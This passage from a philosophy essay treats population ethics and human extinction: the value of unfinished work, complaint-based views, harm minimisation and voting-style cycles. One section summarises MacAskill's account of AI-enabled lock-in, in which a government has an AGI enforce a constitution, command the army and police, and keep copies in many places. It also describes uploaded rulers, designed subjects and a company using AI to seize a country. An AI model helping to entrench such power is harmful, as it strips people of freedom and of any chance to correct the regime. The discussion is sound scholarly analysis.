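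Knutzen also thinks the value of progress is separate from welfare, so finding a complete theory of physics would be meaningful even if it made no one better off. Knutzen considers the objection that this is like arranging a chain of lights in a pattern visible only from space, which no one will ever see. Knutzen replies that scientists care about their work and can find meaning in it, whereas the pattern of lights matters to nobody.

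If this is right, we have a reason to regret a quiet extinction that comes soon. Knutzen doesn't say how strong the reason is, and allows that considerations of welfare might almost always outweigh it. The reason would also no longer apply if people finished the work or could get no further. AI might make this happen sooner, since a generation whose AI systems had completed science would leave much less undone. If AI systems could carry on the work by themselves, completing it might not require any people, and Knutzen would have to explain why it matters that human beings do it.

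If extinction is bad because it leaves work unfinished, the degraded future is better than none as long as the people in it still make progress. It could even be better than careful development, if faster AI development led to more discoveries. Someone who cared only about finishing science would have no reason to mind that later people live at a welfare level of 20 instead of 80.

### The character of the last generation

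In *The Defective Character Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, Bramble argues that an act in a nonidentity case is wrong when, and because, it reflects a morally dubious trait in the person who acts. Heyd also blames parents' character in these cases, but he denies that what they do is wrong.

Bramble uses a variation on the case of Wilma, who knowingly conceives a disabled child rather than take pills for two months. In the variation, she tries to do this but, by a fluke, doesn't conceive. Her act still seems just as wrong, although there is no child she could have harmed or wronged. Bramble infers that the wrongness must lie in why she did it.

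Bramble imagines citizens who support a safe energy policy until someone who has studied population ethics explains that a risky one, which will kill people centuries later, would be worse for no one. One citizen calls this "fabulous news" and changes sides. A warmer person would still mind the thought of all that suffering. Bramble argues that such coldness keeps people from fully enjoying close relationships and great art, and that it is morally dubious because it can spread to others. Bramble doesn't discuss extinction, but the argument might seem well suited to quiet extinction, where there are no children. People who learned that humanity was about to end and felt nothing might be cold in the same way.

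But the last generation could be warm and thoughtful people who simply didn't want children, in which case Bramble's account gives no reason to condemn them. A generation that had children only to profit from their servitude would show a much worse character, so the account could imply that quiet extinction is better than the unfree version of the degraded future. It's unclear whether the account implies the same about the poorer version.

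Bramble also holds that we have a reason not to do something only if it would be worse for somebody. If quiet extinction made no one colder and left everyone with 12, it could still be wrong because it reflected a bad character, but no one would have a reason to avoid it. Bramble accepts this kind of result for a woman who lives alone and influences nobody, but it is much harder to accept for the end of humanity. If the only reason to prevent extinction were that indifference to it might make our neighbours colder, that reason would leave out what most people find terrible about extinction.

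### How much an added value could weigh

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to any view on which humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people. He thinks this added value will at some point conflict with welfare, and that we have no principled way to decide between them. He is responding to Frick's and Scheffler's views and the argument from past sacrifices, but the question of how to decide also arises for the argument from unfinished work.

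Fanciullo compares extinction with a series of possible futures. In our example, each of the hundred later people would have a life either just worth living, at 1, or just not worth living, at −1. If all are at 1, survival is better than extinction. If all are at −1, he expects that even people who believe in an added value will think survival worse. In the futures between these two, people drop from 1 to −1 one at a time. When fifty people are at each level, total welfare is zero, so any added value makes survival better. When one more person drops to −1, the total is −2.

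If survival is now no better than extinction, Fanciullo argues, the added value makes hardly any difference, since it affects the comparison only when total welfare is exactly zero. If survival is still better, it must stop being better at some later point. An added value worth 10 would put that point at fifty-five people with bad lives, and one worth 30 would put it at sixty-five. Fanciullo sees no reason to choose one figure over the other.

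Survival and extinction might be only roughly equal over part of this range, just as we can't rank Einstein's genius against Bach's or call them exactly equal. Fanciullo answers that there would still be a first future that was worse than extinction, and we would have no better way to find it. He prefers the view that only welfare counts, because its answer is always clear: survival is better if total welfare is positive. He admits that this doesn't prove the other views false, since a value besides welfare might have a definite weight that we don't know.

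That is a large concession. We often choose between values without an exact rate of exchange. A government that spends money to save an ancient forest instead of shortening hospital waiting lists can't calculate precisely how much the forest is worth, but we don't conclude that forests have no value of their own. The view that only welfare counts also looks more precise than it is. In his example, Fanciullo stipulates which lives are barely worth living and how to add them up. In practice we would have to decide how much joy makes up for a year of agony, and a utilitarian has no more principled way to do that than Frick has to weigh humanity against misery.

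Fanciullo is also mistaken to think that a value which disappears when total welfare is negative must be small. It could be worth 400 whenever later lives were good on balance, and so give us a strong reason to accept sacrifices to prevent extinction. The real difficulty is that the value would vanish when a single life became slightly bad. Someone who holds this view could avoid this difficulty by saying that the value fades gradually as lives get worse.

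This matters little if we are choosing between careful development and quiet extinction, because welfare and the added value both favour survival, but it matters a great deal if survival might turn out to be miserable. On welfare alone, survival is worth the risk if the chance of the degraded future, rather than the miserable one, is above 20 percent. If humanity's survival has an added value of 400 however badly people live, the required chance falls to 4 percent. If misery cancels that value, it falls only to about 17 percent. Frick writes that our reason to ensure humanity's survival would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if our more immediate descendants' lives weren't worth living, but someone deciding whether to take the risk would need to know which of the two applies.

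## What people in a locked-in or oppressive future could complain about

People living under a lasting tyranny could complain about it, whereas quiet extinction would leave nobody to complain. Complaint-based theories therefore seem to have stronger grounds for condemning an oppressive future than an empty one. How strong those grounds are depends on how bad people's lives would be and whom they would be accusing.

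### How AI could make a regime last

Past tyrannies have ended partly because tyrants die and their successors want different things. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI could remove these and other causes of change. He uses a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards. The feature might be who rules, which values powerful people hold, or who owns what.

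The mechanism MacAskill describes in most detail is a constitution that AI enforces. A government that wanted its laws to last would build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and give it the goal of enforcing those laws. It would put the AGI in charge of the army and police, or build military robots that obeyed the constitution, and keep copies of the AGI in many places so that no one could destroy them all. As the AGI learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

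Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also design their subjects. MacAskill thinks the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse it because they had been designed to, and a dictator who knew no one would ever rebel wouldn't need to spy on anyone. The shocks that brought down earlier regimes could become rare too. A single dominant power would have no foreign rivals, and a society that had already discovered nearly everything would face no disruptive inventions.

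A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. Leaders who could hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He isn't confident that any of it will happen, and much of it assumes that rulers could give an AI exactly the goals they wanted, which developers can't yet do reliably. But even a regime that lasted only one or two centuries would raise the problem of nonidentity.

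### Founders and maintainers

Suppose the leaders of a company use AI to seize control of a country in 2040. A thirty-year-old woman loses her vote, her job and her right to leave. She would have existed whatever they did, so she can complain that they made her worse off. If new medicine keeps her alive until 2340, she will have lived for three centuries without the freedom she could have had.

By the dating rule, a man born under the regime in 2140 can't make the same complaint about the coup, because it came before his conception, but he can complain if officials turn him back at the border in 2165. The officials can't defend themselves by saying that he owes his existence to the regime, just as parents can't excuse mistreating their children by saying that the children owe their existence to them. His complaint against the people who maintain the regime is as good as the woman's complaint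 against the people who founded it.

If a regime's founders never die, they can also maintain it, and later generations could hold them responsible for doing so. For example, an uploaded Stalin still in power in 2165 could have opened the border that year, so someone trapped behind it could complain about him, though only for what he did after that person's conception. The founders' immortality would also make the regime harder to escape.

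An AI-enforced constitution has the opposite effect. Suppose the founders have died and no living person can change the law or turn off the system that enforces it. The border officials can now say they couldn't have let the man through. The AI may wrong him, but only if it can be responsible for what it does. If it can't, only the founders are left to blame, and they made all their decisions before he was conceived. So if people can complain only about being made worse off, locking in a regime more thoroughly leaves its later subjects with fewer people to complain about.

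That can't be an acceptable way to escape blame, which adds to the case for the threshold and rights accounts. On those accounts, the founders can wrong the man just as the slave child's parents wrong their son, even if no living official could have acted differently.

The regime could also create a new nonidentity problem in each generation by designing its subjects. If engineers choose a child's desires before creating her, a different design would probably have led to a different child, so she isn't worse off for being docile. But if they alter the desires of a child who already exists, they may deprive her of a better life. She would have a complaint even if they had made her unable to want to voice it.

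### Complaints that descendants inherit

People who seek reparations for slavery face the same problem, because the descendants of enslaved people would not exist without it. George Sher and Bernard Boxill each argue that later generations can complain about the failure to make up for the original wrong.

Butt (2013), in *Inheriting rights to reparation*, quotes Boxill's example of Tom and Beulah, who win their freedom from slavery but receive no compensation, and then conceive a daughter, Eulah. The government owes them compensation throughout their lives, including after Eulah's conception. If it had paid them then, she would still have existed, and she probably wouldn't have grown up in poverty. She therefore has a complaint about the failure to pay, even if she has none about slavery itself.

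The same reasoning can extend a complaint across many generations. *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice* (Winterbottom, 2012) gives an example in which Xander harms Yogi and never compensates him. Yogi later has a daughter, Zena, and would have spent some of the money on her. Xander's continuing refusal to pay therefore leaves Zena worse off, and he owes her compensation too. If he doesn't pay Zena either, and she has a son who would have benefited, Xander also owes the son.

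But Yogi might have spent the compensation on himself. According to what Andrew Cohen calls the voluntarist objection, it was his to use as he liked, so Zena has lost only a windfall and Xander owes her nothing for it. Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, thinks Sher and Boxill's argument is convincing but incomplete, and that children can claim only for gains in welfare that the wrongdoer unjustly denied them. Winterbottom finds the objection less convincing. Suppose a governor intends to spare a prisoner's life, but the prisoner's enemy forces her to let the execution go ahead. The prisoner's family has a strong claim against the enemy, even though the governor had been free to decide either way. This seems right, and it shows that a loss can be someone's fault even if avoiding it also depended on another person's choice.

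People also disagree about whether these claims fade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that a descendant's claim may weaken as her situation depends more on what she and her family have done since. Butt objects that this treats the refusal to pay as a single event in the past. He imagines a gambler who bets all his money on the number 13 every birthday and always loses. If someone who owed the gambler compensation had paid it ten years ago, he would have lost that too, but Butt argues that he is still entitled to the money now, just as he would be ten seconds after a losing bet.

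Jeremy Waldron argues that changed circumstances can sometimes cancel an old claim. In his example, one group wrongly uses another's waterhole, and then an ecological disaster leaves everyone needing it, so justice requires the owners to share. The rulers of a locked-in state might similarly argue that everyone has come to depend on the AI systems their predecessors used to seize power. But the state would have created that dependence itself, whereas no one in Waldron's example causes the disaster in order to keep the water.

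In one respect, Sher and Boxill's argument suits a locked-in regime better than it suits slavery. Someone who seeks reparations for slavery has to say who owes reparations now that the slaveholders are dead. Winterbottom sets this question aside, but thinks the best answer is an agent that lasts from one generation to the next. A regime that never ends would be such an agent. The man born in 2140 could say that the regime owed his parents their property and freedom, and that it made his life worse by refusing to return both after his conception.

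However, this argument works only if someone in an earlier generation was wronged and so had a claim to pass on. In the degraded future, the ten present people have 12 each, which is the most they get in any of the five outcomes. If no one has wronged them, they have no claim to pass on to the hundred people at 20. A government could therefore treat its own generation well and set up institutions that would oppress their grandchildren, without the grandchildren inheriting a claim of this kind.

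Even if there is a debt, it may be small. Suppose compensating the parents after their children's birth would have raised the children's welfare from 20 to 25. Each child could claim 5, but not the 60-point gap between them and the people who would have lived at 80 after careful development. Inherited claims cover only what a regime could still have done for the people it had, so they don't give anyone a complaint about the decision to found it.

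### Misery, servitude and missed opportunities

The complaint against the founders is easiest to support when they bring about lives worth avoiding. Thomas gives a case in which the current generation can make a small sacrifice so that three people with good lives exist instead of three others with slightly bad ones. If it refuses, the three people with bad lives have a complaint, which could easily outweigh the current generation's complaint about making the sacrifice. Even a narrow view can therefore favour the sacrifice. Thomas concludes that a great many views would support efforts to make bad future lives fewer and less severe.

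In the five-outcome example, careful development leaves the ten present people worse off by a total of 20, while the hundred people in the miserable future have a total welfare of 500 below zero. Hardly anyone who counts both groups would choose the miserable future. People who count only those alive now would choose it, as would Heyd, who thinks a person's interests never count against creating that person.

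Misery doesn't necessarily give people a stronger complaint than extinction does. In violent extinction, each of the ten present people loses 8, while each person in the miserable future is only 5 below zero. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time should think the killing more objectionable, unless later lives are worse than −8. Someone who adds complaints together will find the miserable future more objectionable, because its complaints total 500 and those against extinction total 80. People in the miserable future may also have a much larger complaint against the officials who maintain it. If those officials could raise them from −5 to 20 but refuse, each person loses 25.

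The case is weaker if people are unfree but have lives worth living, as in the comfortable version of the degraded future. Suppose their welfare is 20 and would be 35 if officials freed them. Each then has a complaint about a loss of 15, but only against the officials. If their comforts fully make up for their lack of freedom, they have lost no welfare and have to appeal to a right to be free.

This is harder still when people have been designed to be content. People whose makers gave them a deep love of the regime might be miserable without it. If welfare were the only basis for complaint, they could complain about anyone who liberated them but not about the officials who kept them in servitude. This is a good reason to think that people can complain about more than their welfare.

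People who live comfortably in a future that could have been much better have the weakest complaints. Some forms of lock-in wouldn't require a tyrant. MacAskill suggests that new generations may be a source of moral progress because they don't simply inherit their parents' views, and that this source could be lost if people could choose what their children would value. He also points out that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. Imagine that, as a result, later people live at a welfare level of 80, when wiser values or a fairer division would have led to different people living at 160. They are free, and no one can now do better for them, so it is hard to see what they could complain about. The threshold accounts don't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an account based on having enough may not even give us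 a reason to prefer a future in which everyone lives far above the threshold to one with no people.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows how much this matters for policy with an example in which terrorists will soon be able to make weapons that could kill everyone. In the example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable.

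We can apply these figures to careful development by supposing that it carries a 1 percent risk of violent extinction, and that the government would remove this risk but leave later people at 76 instead of 80, without making present people worse off. If we add up welfare, we should reject the government, because it lowers later people's welfare by 400 and prevents an expected loss of only about 81. We should also reject it under Thomas's wide formula. On a narrow view, if forming the government changes who is born, the people at 76 have lost nothing, and present people should accept it because it removes a small chance that terrorists will kill them.

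According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, people can be longtermists without being utilitarians or accepting the total view. The example supports this for wide views. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill very conservatively estimate that the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. On a wide view, such numbers give us no reason to ensure that these people exist, but if about as many people will exist either way, the numbers make it extremely important how well those people live. On a narrow view, the case for longtermism is much weaker, though the long-term future would still matter if it might contain bad lives, if people alive now might live to see it, or if we could affect later people without changing who they are.

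### Very small chances of helping

Curran argues that even if we could set nonidentity aside, and people in the far future had the same claims on us as people alive today, their complaints would usually still be too weak to determine what we should do.

In a case called Chancy Treatment, each of 100 million people has a 0.005 percent risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove the risk. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. We can either give everyone else the pill or treat Arthur. The pill would save 5,000 lives on average, but a contractualist has to compare Arthur's complaint with the others' one at a time. If an early death means losing forty years of life, Arthur stands to lose forty years, while each of the others stands to lose an average of about eighteen hours, so on this view we should treat Arthur.

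This calculation measures complaints before the event (*ex ante*), comparing what each particular person can expect with and without the pill. We could instead measure complaints after the event (*ex post*), based on what will happen to somebody, whoever that turns out to be. If the 100 million risks are independent, we can be practically certain that about 5,000 people will die without the pill. Each of them will then have a complaint as strong as Arthur's, and contractualists usually allow us to save the greater number when complaints are equally strong.

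Another of Curran's cases shows why neither approach is obviously right. A disease will kill exactly one person in a group of a million, and no one knows who. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone nauseous, and for each person the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Everyone therefore has a reason to refuse the pill beforehand, but afterward one person's death outweighs the nausea anyone else would have felt.

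Curran argues that people who want to help the far future can't rely on complaints after the event for most catastrophes, because most catastrophes strike everyone or no one. Suppose the disease in Chancy Treatment will infect either all 100 million people or none. The average number of deaths without the pill is still 5,000, but no possible outcome has 5,000 deaths. We have to consider 100 million complaints of death and discount each by 99.995 percent, the chance that the pill will make no difference, which leaves each complaint as weak after the event as it was before.

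*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill a country's 100 million people. The research would save fifty lives on average. But if each death again means losing forty years of life, the research gives each person in the country only about ten more minutes on average.

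Some philosophers let complaints add up when each is serious enough compared with the complaint on the other side. They might save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, but would never let a man die to save any number of train passengers from being late. Curran doesn't think tiny risks are serious enough. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking across a dangerous road. He ought to cross and help, despite a very small chance that a car will kill him. If Harry can't put his own tiny risk before the child's life, she infers, many people's tiny risks can't add up to outweigh a life either.

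Critics will probably resist this step. It would be selfish of Harry to let the child choke for his own safety, but a government that considers the risks to 100 million people isn't being selfish. Curran would reply that in the AI case, the philanthropist can't tell the ten patients that other people would have died if he had saved them, because almost certainly no one would have.

Another way to strengthen the far future's case is to decide which complaints are serious enough before discounting them for probability. A possible death from AI would then count as a death, and we could add up all 100 million before discounting. Curran answers that this would make us absurdly cautious. We could never let planes fly over an island with one inhabitant, however unlikely a plane was to fall on him, because no amount of travel time saved is serious enough to compare with a death.

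Her conclusion depends on the claim that we can change the prospects of people in the far future only very slightly. This is plausible for a philanthropist making a donation, but less so for a government deciding whether to allow a system that could take control of its army. In the earlier example, a pause in AI development leaves each present person worse off by 2 and might leave later people at 80 instead of 20. If we set aside nonidentity, a later person's complaint is stronger than a present person's when the pause has more than a 1 in 30 chance of success. This is true both before and after the event, because the pause will help either all of the later people or none of them. Under Thomas's formula, which adds up the gains, the chance needed was only 1 in 300. If there were a billion later people, the chance needed under his formula would be far smaller, but the 1 in 30 threshold would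 stay the same.

Curran also allows that we might give extra weight to people likely to be very badly off. That would strengthen complaints about the miserable future more than complaints about the degraded one.

### Volcanoes and earthquakes

Her argument seems to rule out some precautions that nearly everyone supports. In a case she calls Natural Disaster, there is a 0.05 percent chance that a volcano will erupt and kill all ten million people in a nearby city. We can pay either for an engineering project that would protect them or for treatment for Donald, who will otherwise die. Most people think governments should protect cities from volcanoes even when the money could treat patients instead. But the volcano will kill either everyone in the city or no one, so contractualism seems to require us to treat Donald.

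Curran first replies that we can judge a whole programme of precautions instead of each project. Someone with tickets in enough different lotteries will almost certainly win one of them, even though each ticket will almost certainly lose. Similarly, a government that protects many towns from floods, eruptions and earthquakes can be confident of saving lives somewhere. She doubts that this would justify work on catastrophes in the far future, because each project changes the chances so little that we would need an impractical number of them.

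She admits the reply has limits. A programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a complaint of death discounted by 30 percent is still weaker than that of a patient who will certainly die. A government could also justify a useless project by adding it to a programme that already saves lives.

Her second reply is that the chance of saving anyone is low for different reasons in the cases of earthquakes and far-future catastrophes. Engineers know how to build houses that withstand earthquakes, and such a house is unlikely to save anyone this year only because earthquakes are rare. Over a longer period, an earthquake becomes likely, and the house becomes likely to save someone. With catastrophes in the far future, the chance is low because we don't know whether anything we do now will work, and considering a longer period doesn't make us more confident.

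Some protections against tyranny may be more like earthquake-proof houses than Curran's argument suggests. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any decade that someone will try to seize power with military AI. Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one attempt is about 87 percent. If governments could build military systems that reliably refused to take part, those systems would very probably protect someone, so later people's complaints would need little discounting. But while engineers can learn from a house that collapses and build the next one better, a single successful coup could lead to a regime that removed the protection for good, so the systems would have to work every time.

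Curran doesn't insist that we accept her conclusion about the far future, and she recognises that some readers will take it as a reason to reject theories that don't allow complaints to be added together. She thinks a plausible theory must forbid letting a man die so that a trainload of passengers can arrive on time, and must at least permit guarding against catastrophes, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

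## How counting complaints can rank extinction above a populated future

A theory on which we should minimize complaints can rank extinction above a populated future. If no one lives after the present generation, there are no later people to complain. In a populated future, every later person who suffers, or who could have fared better, adds to the complaints, and people with good lives don't offset them. If extinction doesn't harm present people, it produces no complaints at all, so no populated future can rank higher.

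The harm minimisation view is the simplest theory of this kind. Thomas traces it to a 1982 paper by Michael McDermott, and Meacham later combined it with his rules for pairing people. If we know what each option would lead to, we apply the view in four steps:

1. For each person who exists under an option, find the highest welfare that person has under any available option. If there is an option under which the person never exists, count their welfare there as zero.
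2. Subtract the welfare the person has under the option we are assessing. The difference is the harm this option does to that person.
3. Add up the harm to everyone who exists under the option.
4. Choose the option with the least total harm, or any of them if several tie.

We assign zero welfare to nonexistence only to find a person's highest welfare across the options. Someone at −5 who need not have existed therefore suffers a harm of 5. We add up only the harms to people who exist, so a person who doesn't exist never counts as a victim. Meacham considers doing without the zero, but then someone who existed under only one option could never be harmed by it, however wretched their life.

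"Harm" has a technical meaning here. Thornley imagines that you can give a stranger £0, £10 or £11. If you give £10, you do the stranger a harm of 1, because you could have given £11, even though they end up £10 richer.

If all five outcomes in our example are available, careful development causes 20 units of harm, violent extinction 80 and the miserable future 500. The degraded future and quiet extinction cause no harm. The view already ranks quiet extinction above careful development, because careful development requires each present person to give up 2 units of welfare. In the cases below, present people have 12 units each unless stated otherwise, so any complaints come from later people.

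### A happy future with some misery in it

Suppose that if humanity survives, 90 later people will each have a welfare of 20 and 10 will each have a welfare of −5. Total welfare will be 1,870, compared with 120 in quiet extinction. But survival causes 50 units of harm, 5 to each of the ten miserable people, and quiet extinction causes none. On the harm minimisation view, we should therefore let humanity die out. The same would follow if the other 90 each had a welfare of 20,000, or if only one person had a welfare slightly below zero.

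Thomas illustrates this with a smaller case, Mixed Addition. We can create either no one or three people. Eve and Cain would have good lives, with welfare of 10 each, and Abel would have a slightly bad life, at −1. Only Abel would have a complaint, so on this view we must create no one. Any realistic future will contain some people like Abel, so Thomas concludes that the view typically favours extinction.

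Some people would accept this. Simon Knutsson thinks that adding beings never makes things better in itself, and that the best possible population size is zero. He admires a theory of Wolf's that ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other considerations only to break ties. That theory would rank extinction higher because of the ten people at −5.

Meacham is less willing to accept it, and he replies to Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug, who used the extinction case against views like his. He says that our reactions to the case may come from beliefs about a right to have children or the value of the species, which have nothing to do with whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones. He adds that a couple can't assume that having a child will cause more harm than not having one, since either decision will affect countless other people in unpredictable ways. This is true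 of one couple while other people keep having children, but not of a whole generation, because if no one has children, there will be no later people to harm.

To remove these distractions, Meacham imagines a deity choosing between two worlds full of flourishing people. One world also contains two extra people, one as happy as you like and the other with a life just barely not worth living. Under harm minimisation, the deity should leave the pair out, and Meacham no longer finds this counterintuitive. But much less depends on the deity's choice, since a flourishing world exists either way. We might accept leaving out the pair and still think it absurd to give up ninety good lives to avoid ten slightly bad ones.

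The view's implications for ordinary parents are a better test. In another of Thomas's cases, we can create Eve and then toss a coin. If it lands heads or tails, she will have a wonderful life, with welfare of 100, but if it lands on its edge, her life will be slightly bad, at −1. If we must minimise expected harm, we must not create her, because heads and tails do her no harm and the edge does her a little. Since any child might have a bad life, nobody would be permitted to have children unless the alternative did more harm. Thomas rejects this conclusion, as almost everyone would.

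He argues that we should judge mixed populations the same way we judge Eve's coin. Suppose that each of the hundred later people has a 90 percent chance of living at a welfare level of 20 and a 10 percent chance of living at −5, for an expected welfare of 17.5, and that exactly ten will be unlucky. If it would be permissible to create one person with these prospects, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to create a hundred. And if it doesn't matter which ten are unlucky, creating the hundred would also be permissible when we know who those ten are.

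Meacham suggests that comparing each person's expected welfare under different options could avoid the trouble with risk. Thomas shows that this goes wrong in the opposite direction. If quiet extinction were certain, none of the hundred people would exist, so none would be harmed. But suppose there were a one in a billion chance that extinction would fail and these people would be born after all. Each would then exist in at least one possible result of choosing extinction, with an expected welfare of nearly zero instead of 17.5. If that counted as a harm, choosing extinction would do about 1,750 units of harm. A tiny chance of failure would make a harmless choice very harmful, and the view would become almost the same as adding up everyone's expected welfare.

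Contractualists who compare complaints one at a time must also decide how to treat risk. Before the outcome is known, no one has a complaint about the mixed future if everyone's expected welfare is 17.5. Once it is known, ten people each have a complaint of 5, while no one could have complained about quiet extinction. A contractualist who measures complaints after the outcome is known and gives no weight to claims to exist would have to favour extinction too.

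### Two good futures that rule each other out

The harm minimisation view can favour extinction even if no one will ever have a bad life. Suppose a government can build an AI-run health service in the north or the south, but not both. The same hundred people will be born either way, half in each region. Those who get the service will have a welfare level of 30, and the others 20. The government can also choose quiet extinction.

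| Option | 50 later people in the north | 50 later people in the south | Total welfare | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in the north | 30 each | 20 each | 2,620 | 500 |
| Build in the south | 20 each | 30 each | 2,620 | 500 |
| Quiet extinction | None | None | 120 | 0 |

Wherever the government builds, fifty people could each have had 10 more, so the view requires extinction. If the government could build only in the north, no one could have fared better, and the view would permit survival. On this view, creating any of these people becomes wrong because there are two good ways to do it.

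Choices like this are common. Thornley gives the example of a woman early in a pregnancy with twins, who will have to divide her time, money and attention between them. She could raise them so that Amy has 99 and Bobby 100, or the reverse. If she treats them equally, she could still have made either one better off by favouring that child. Whatever she does, at least one twin will have a complaint. If complaints count against creating the twins and their good lives don't count in favour, she ought to end the pregnancy.

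McDermott himself came to think this was a more serious problem for harm minimisation than nonidentity is. In *Harms and objections* (2019), he objects that the theory forbids creating people with good lives whenever a different arrangement would have left some better off and others worse off. He proposes another theory to avoid this.

If someone with a welfare level of 20 complains that she could have had 30, we would expect the remedy to be giving her 30. Under harm minimisation, her complaint instead counts as a reason for her never to have lived, which would do nothing for her. Joe Horton calls this the problem of backfiring complaints.

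Jacob Ross describes a closely related problem, avoiding improvable lives. Suppose we have three options: Adam lives alone at 10, Adam and Eve both live at 20, or Adam suffers terribly at −200 while Eve lives at 100. It would clearly be best for both to live at 20. But that option does 80 units of harm, because Eve could have had 100, while leaving Adam alone does only 10, because he could have had 20. Harm minimisation therefore requires Adam to live alone. Eve would have a complaint at 20 only because Adam could have been made to suffer for her benefit, yet on this view that complaint is enough to rule out creating her.

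Meacham's rules for pairing people help with the health service. If none of the later people exists yet, we pair people across the two futures in whatever way does the least harm, so we pair people at 30 with people at 30, and people at 20 with people at 20. No one then has a complaint, and the government may build in either region. But suppose the alternative to building in the north is a national service that would leave fifty people at 28 and fifty at 22. The rules pair the people at 30 with those at 28, and the people at 20 with those at 22. Each future then does 100 units of harm, and the view again requires extinction. The same thing can happen whenever one good future is more equal than another.

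Meacham describes a case with this structure, called Asymmetric Creation, in which we can create no one, two people at 5 and 10, or two people at 6 and 9. His view requires us to create no one. He admits this looks odd, but thinks we are misled by noticing that either pair would be permissible if the other weren't available. He argues that adding an option can make another option wrong. For example, if the second pair would instead be at 10 and 20, we may create that pair or no one, but not the pair at 5 and 10, even though the pair at 5 and 10 would be permissible if the better pair weren't available.

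That example is not enough to show, as he needs to, that it is wrong to create either pair in Asymmetric Creation. Creating the pair at 5 and 10 is wrong because we are free to create two people in a better way. In Asymmetric Creation, each pair has 15 in total and neither is clearly better, so the sensible conclusion is that we may create either one.

### A cycle among three outcomes

Wide views might seem to avoid these problems, since people who hold them care how well later people live, whoever they turn out to be. But suppose we can choose careful development, the degraded future or quiet extinction, and we use the wide, hard version of Thomas's formula, which ignores surplus good lives. If we compare the outcomes two at a time, we get these results:

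| Choice | What we ought to choose | Strength of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Careful development or the degraded future | Careful development | 5,980 |
| The degraded future or quiet extinction | Either | 0 |
| Quiet extinction or careful development | Quiet extinction | 20 |

Careful development beats the degraded future because later people live much better. The degraded future ties with quiet extinction because present people have 12 each in both and the later lives are a surplus. Quiet extinction beats careful development because present people have 12 each instead of 10. We can't rank the three in a way that fits all of these results.

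Similar cycles occur in elections. A majority of voters may prefer Ann to Bob, another majority Bob to Carla, and a third Carla to Ann. One solution, known as beatpath, takes account of the size of each majority. Thomas adapts it by using the strength of our reasons for choosing one option over another. (He discusses cycles and hard views at more length in the working paper than in the published version.)

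An option X is beatpath-better than an option Y if, for some strength α,

- a chain of available options leads from Y to X, such that at every step we ought to choose the next option over the one before, for reasons of strength at least α, and
- no such chain leads from X back to Y.

We may choose an option if no other option is beatpath-better than it. A chain is only as strong as its weakest step.

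In our example, a step of strength 5,980 leads from the degraded future to careful development, and one of strength 20 leads from there to quiet extinction. No step leads away from quiet extinction, because a tie doesn't mean we ought to choose the other option. Quiet extinction is therefore beatpath-better than both populated futures, and it is the only outcome we may choose. Counting the tie as a step of strength zero wouldn't change this, because the chain out of extinction would still be weaker than the chain into it.

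This is a strange result for a wide view. If careful development were impossible, we could choose the degraded future. Once careful development is possible, the degraded future is wrong because people could live much better. But careful development is also wrong, because ten people would each lose 2 units, so we end up with no later people.

Thomas discusses another method, proposed by Vong, which would favour careful development. For each option, we add up the reasons for choosing it over each alternative and subtract the reasons against. Careful development scores 5,960 (5,980 minus 20), quiet extinction scores 20, and the degraded future scores −5,980. But an option can do well on this method just because a worse version of it is available. Suppose we can create no one, create Eve with a good life, or create her with 10 more units of welfare. Vong's method requires us to create Eve with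 the better life, because that option gets 10 points for being better than the worse version. Anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry should say that we may still create no one.

The beatpath verdict also depends on how much the last generation would mind being the last. If its members had a welfare of only 10.5 each, the degraded future would beat quiet extinction by 15, and quiet extinction would beat careful development by only 5. A chain of strength 15 would then lead from extinction through the degraded future to careful development, which would become the only permissible choice. The turning point is a welfare of 11, where either extinction or careful development would be permissible.

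A childless world might well leave people worse off by more than 1 unit out of 12, so someone who holds this view may be able to avoid the verdict in practice. But whether a hundred people should live at 80 would then depend on how much ten others would miss having a next generation.

### Which futures lose to extinction

The claim that extinction is better than survival can mean different things, depending on whether the surviving population would be miserable, mixed or merely worse off than other people would have been. The table shows what several views imply when quiet extinction is the only alternative and present people have 12 either way. It includes theories by Horton and Abelard Podgorski, which Thornley sets out and criticises in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. For Horton's theory, I assume that all the later people are alive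 at once.

| View | Miserable: 100 at −5 | Mixed: 90 at 20 and 10 at −5 | Degraded: 100 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Extinction | Survival | Survival |
| Harm minimisation | Extinction | Extinction | Either |
| Horton's theory | Extinction | Either | Either |
| Podgorski's theory | Extinction | Either | Either |
| Thomas's wide, hard view | Extinction | Either | Either |
| Heyd's view | Either | Either | Either |

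Anyone who adds up welfare will also prefer extinction to the miserable future, so this preference is not peculiar to complaint-based theories. Heyd and people who count only those alive now are indifferent between the two outcomes, which most of us would find more troubling than a preference for extinction.

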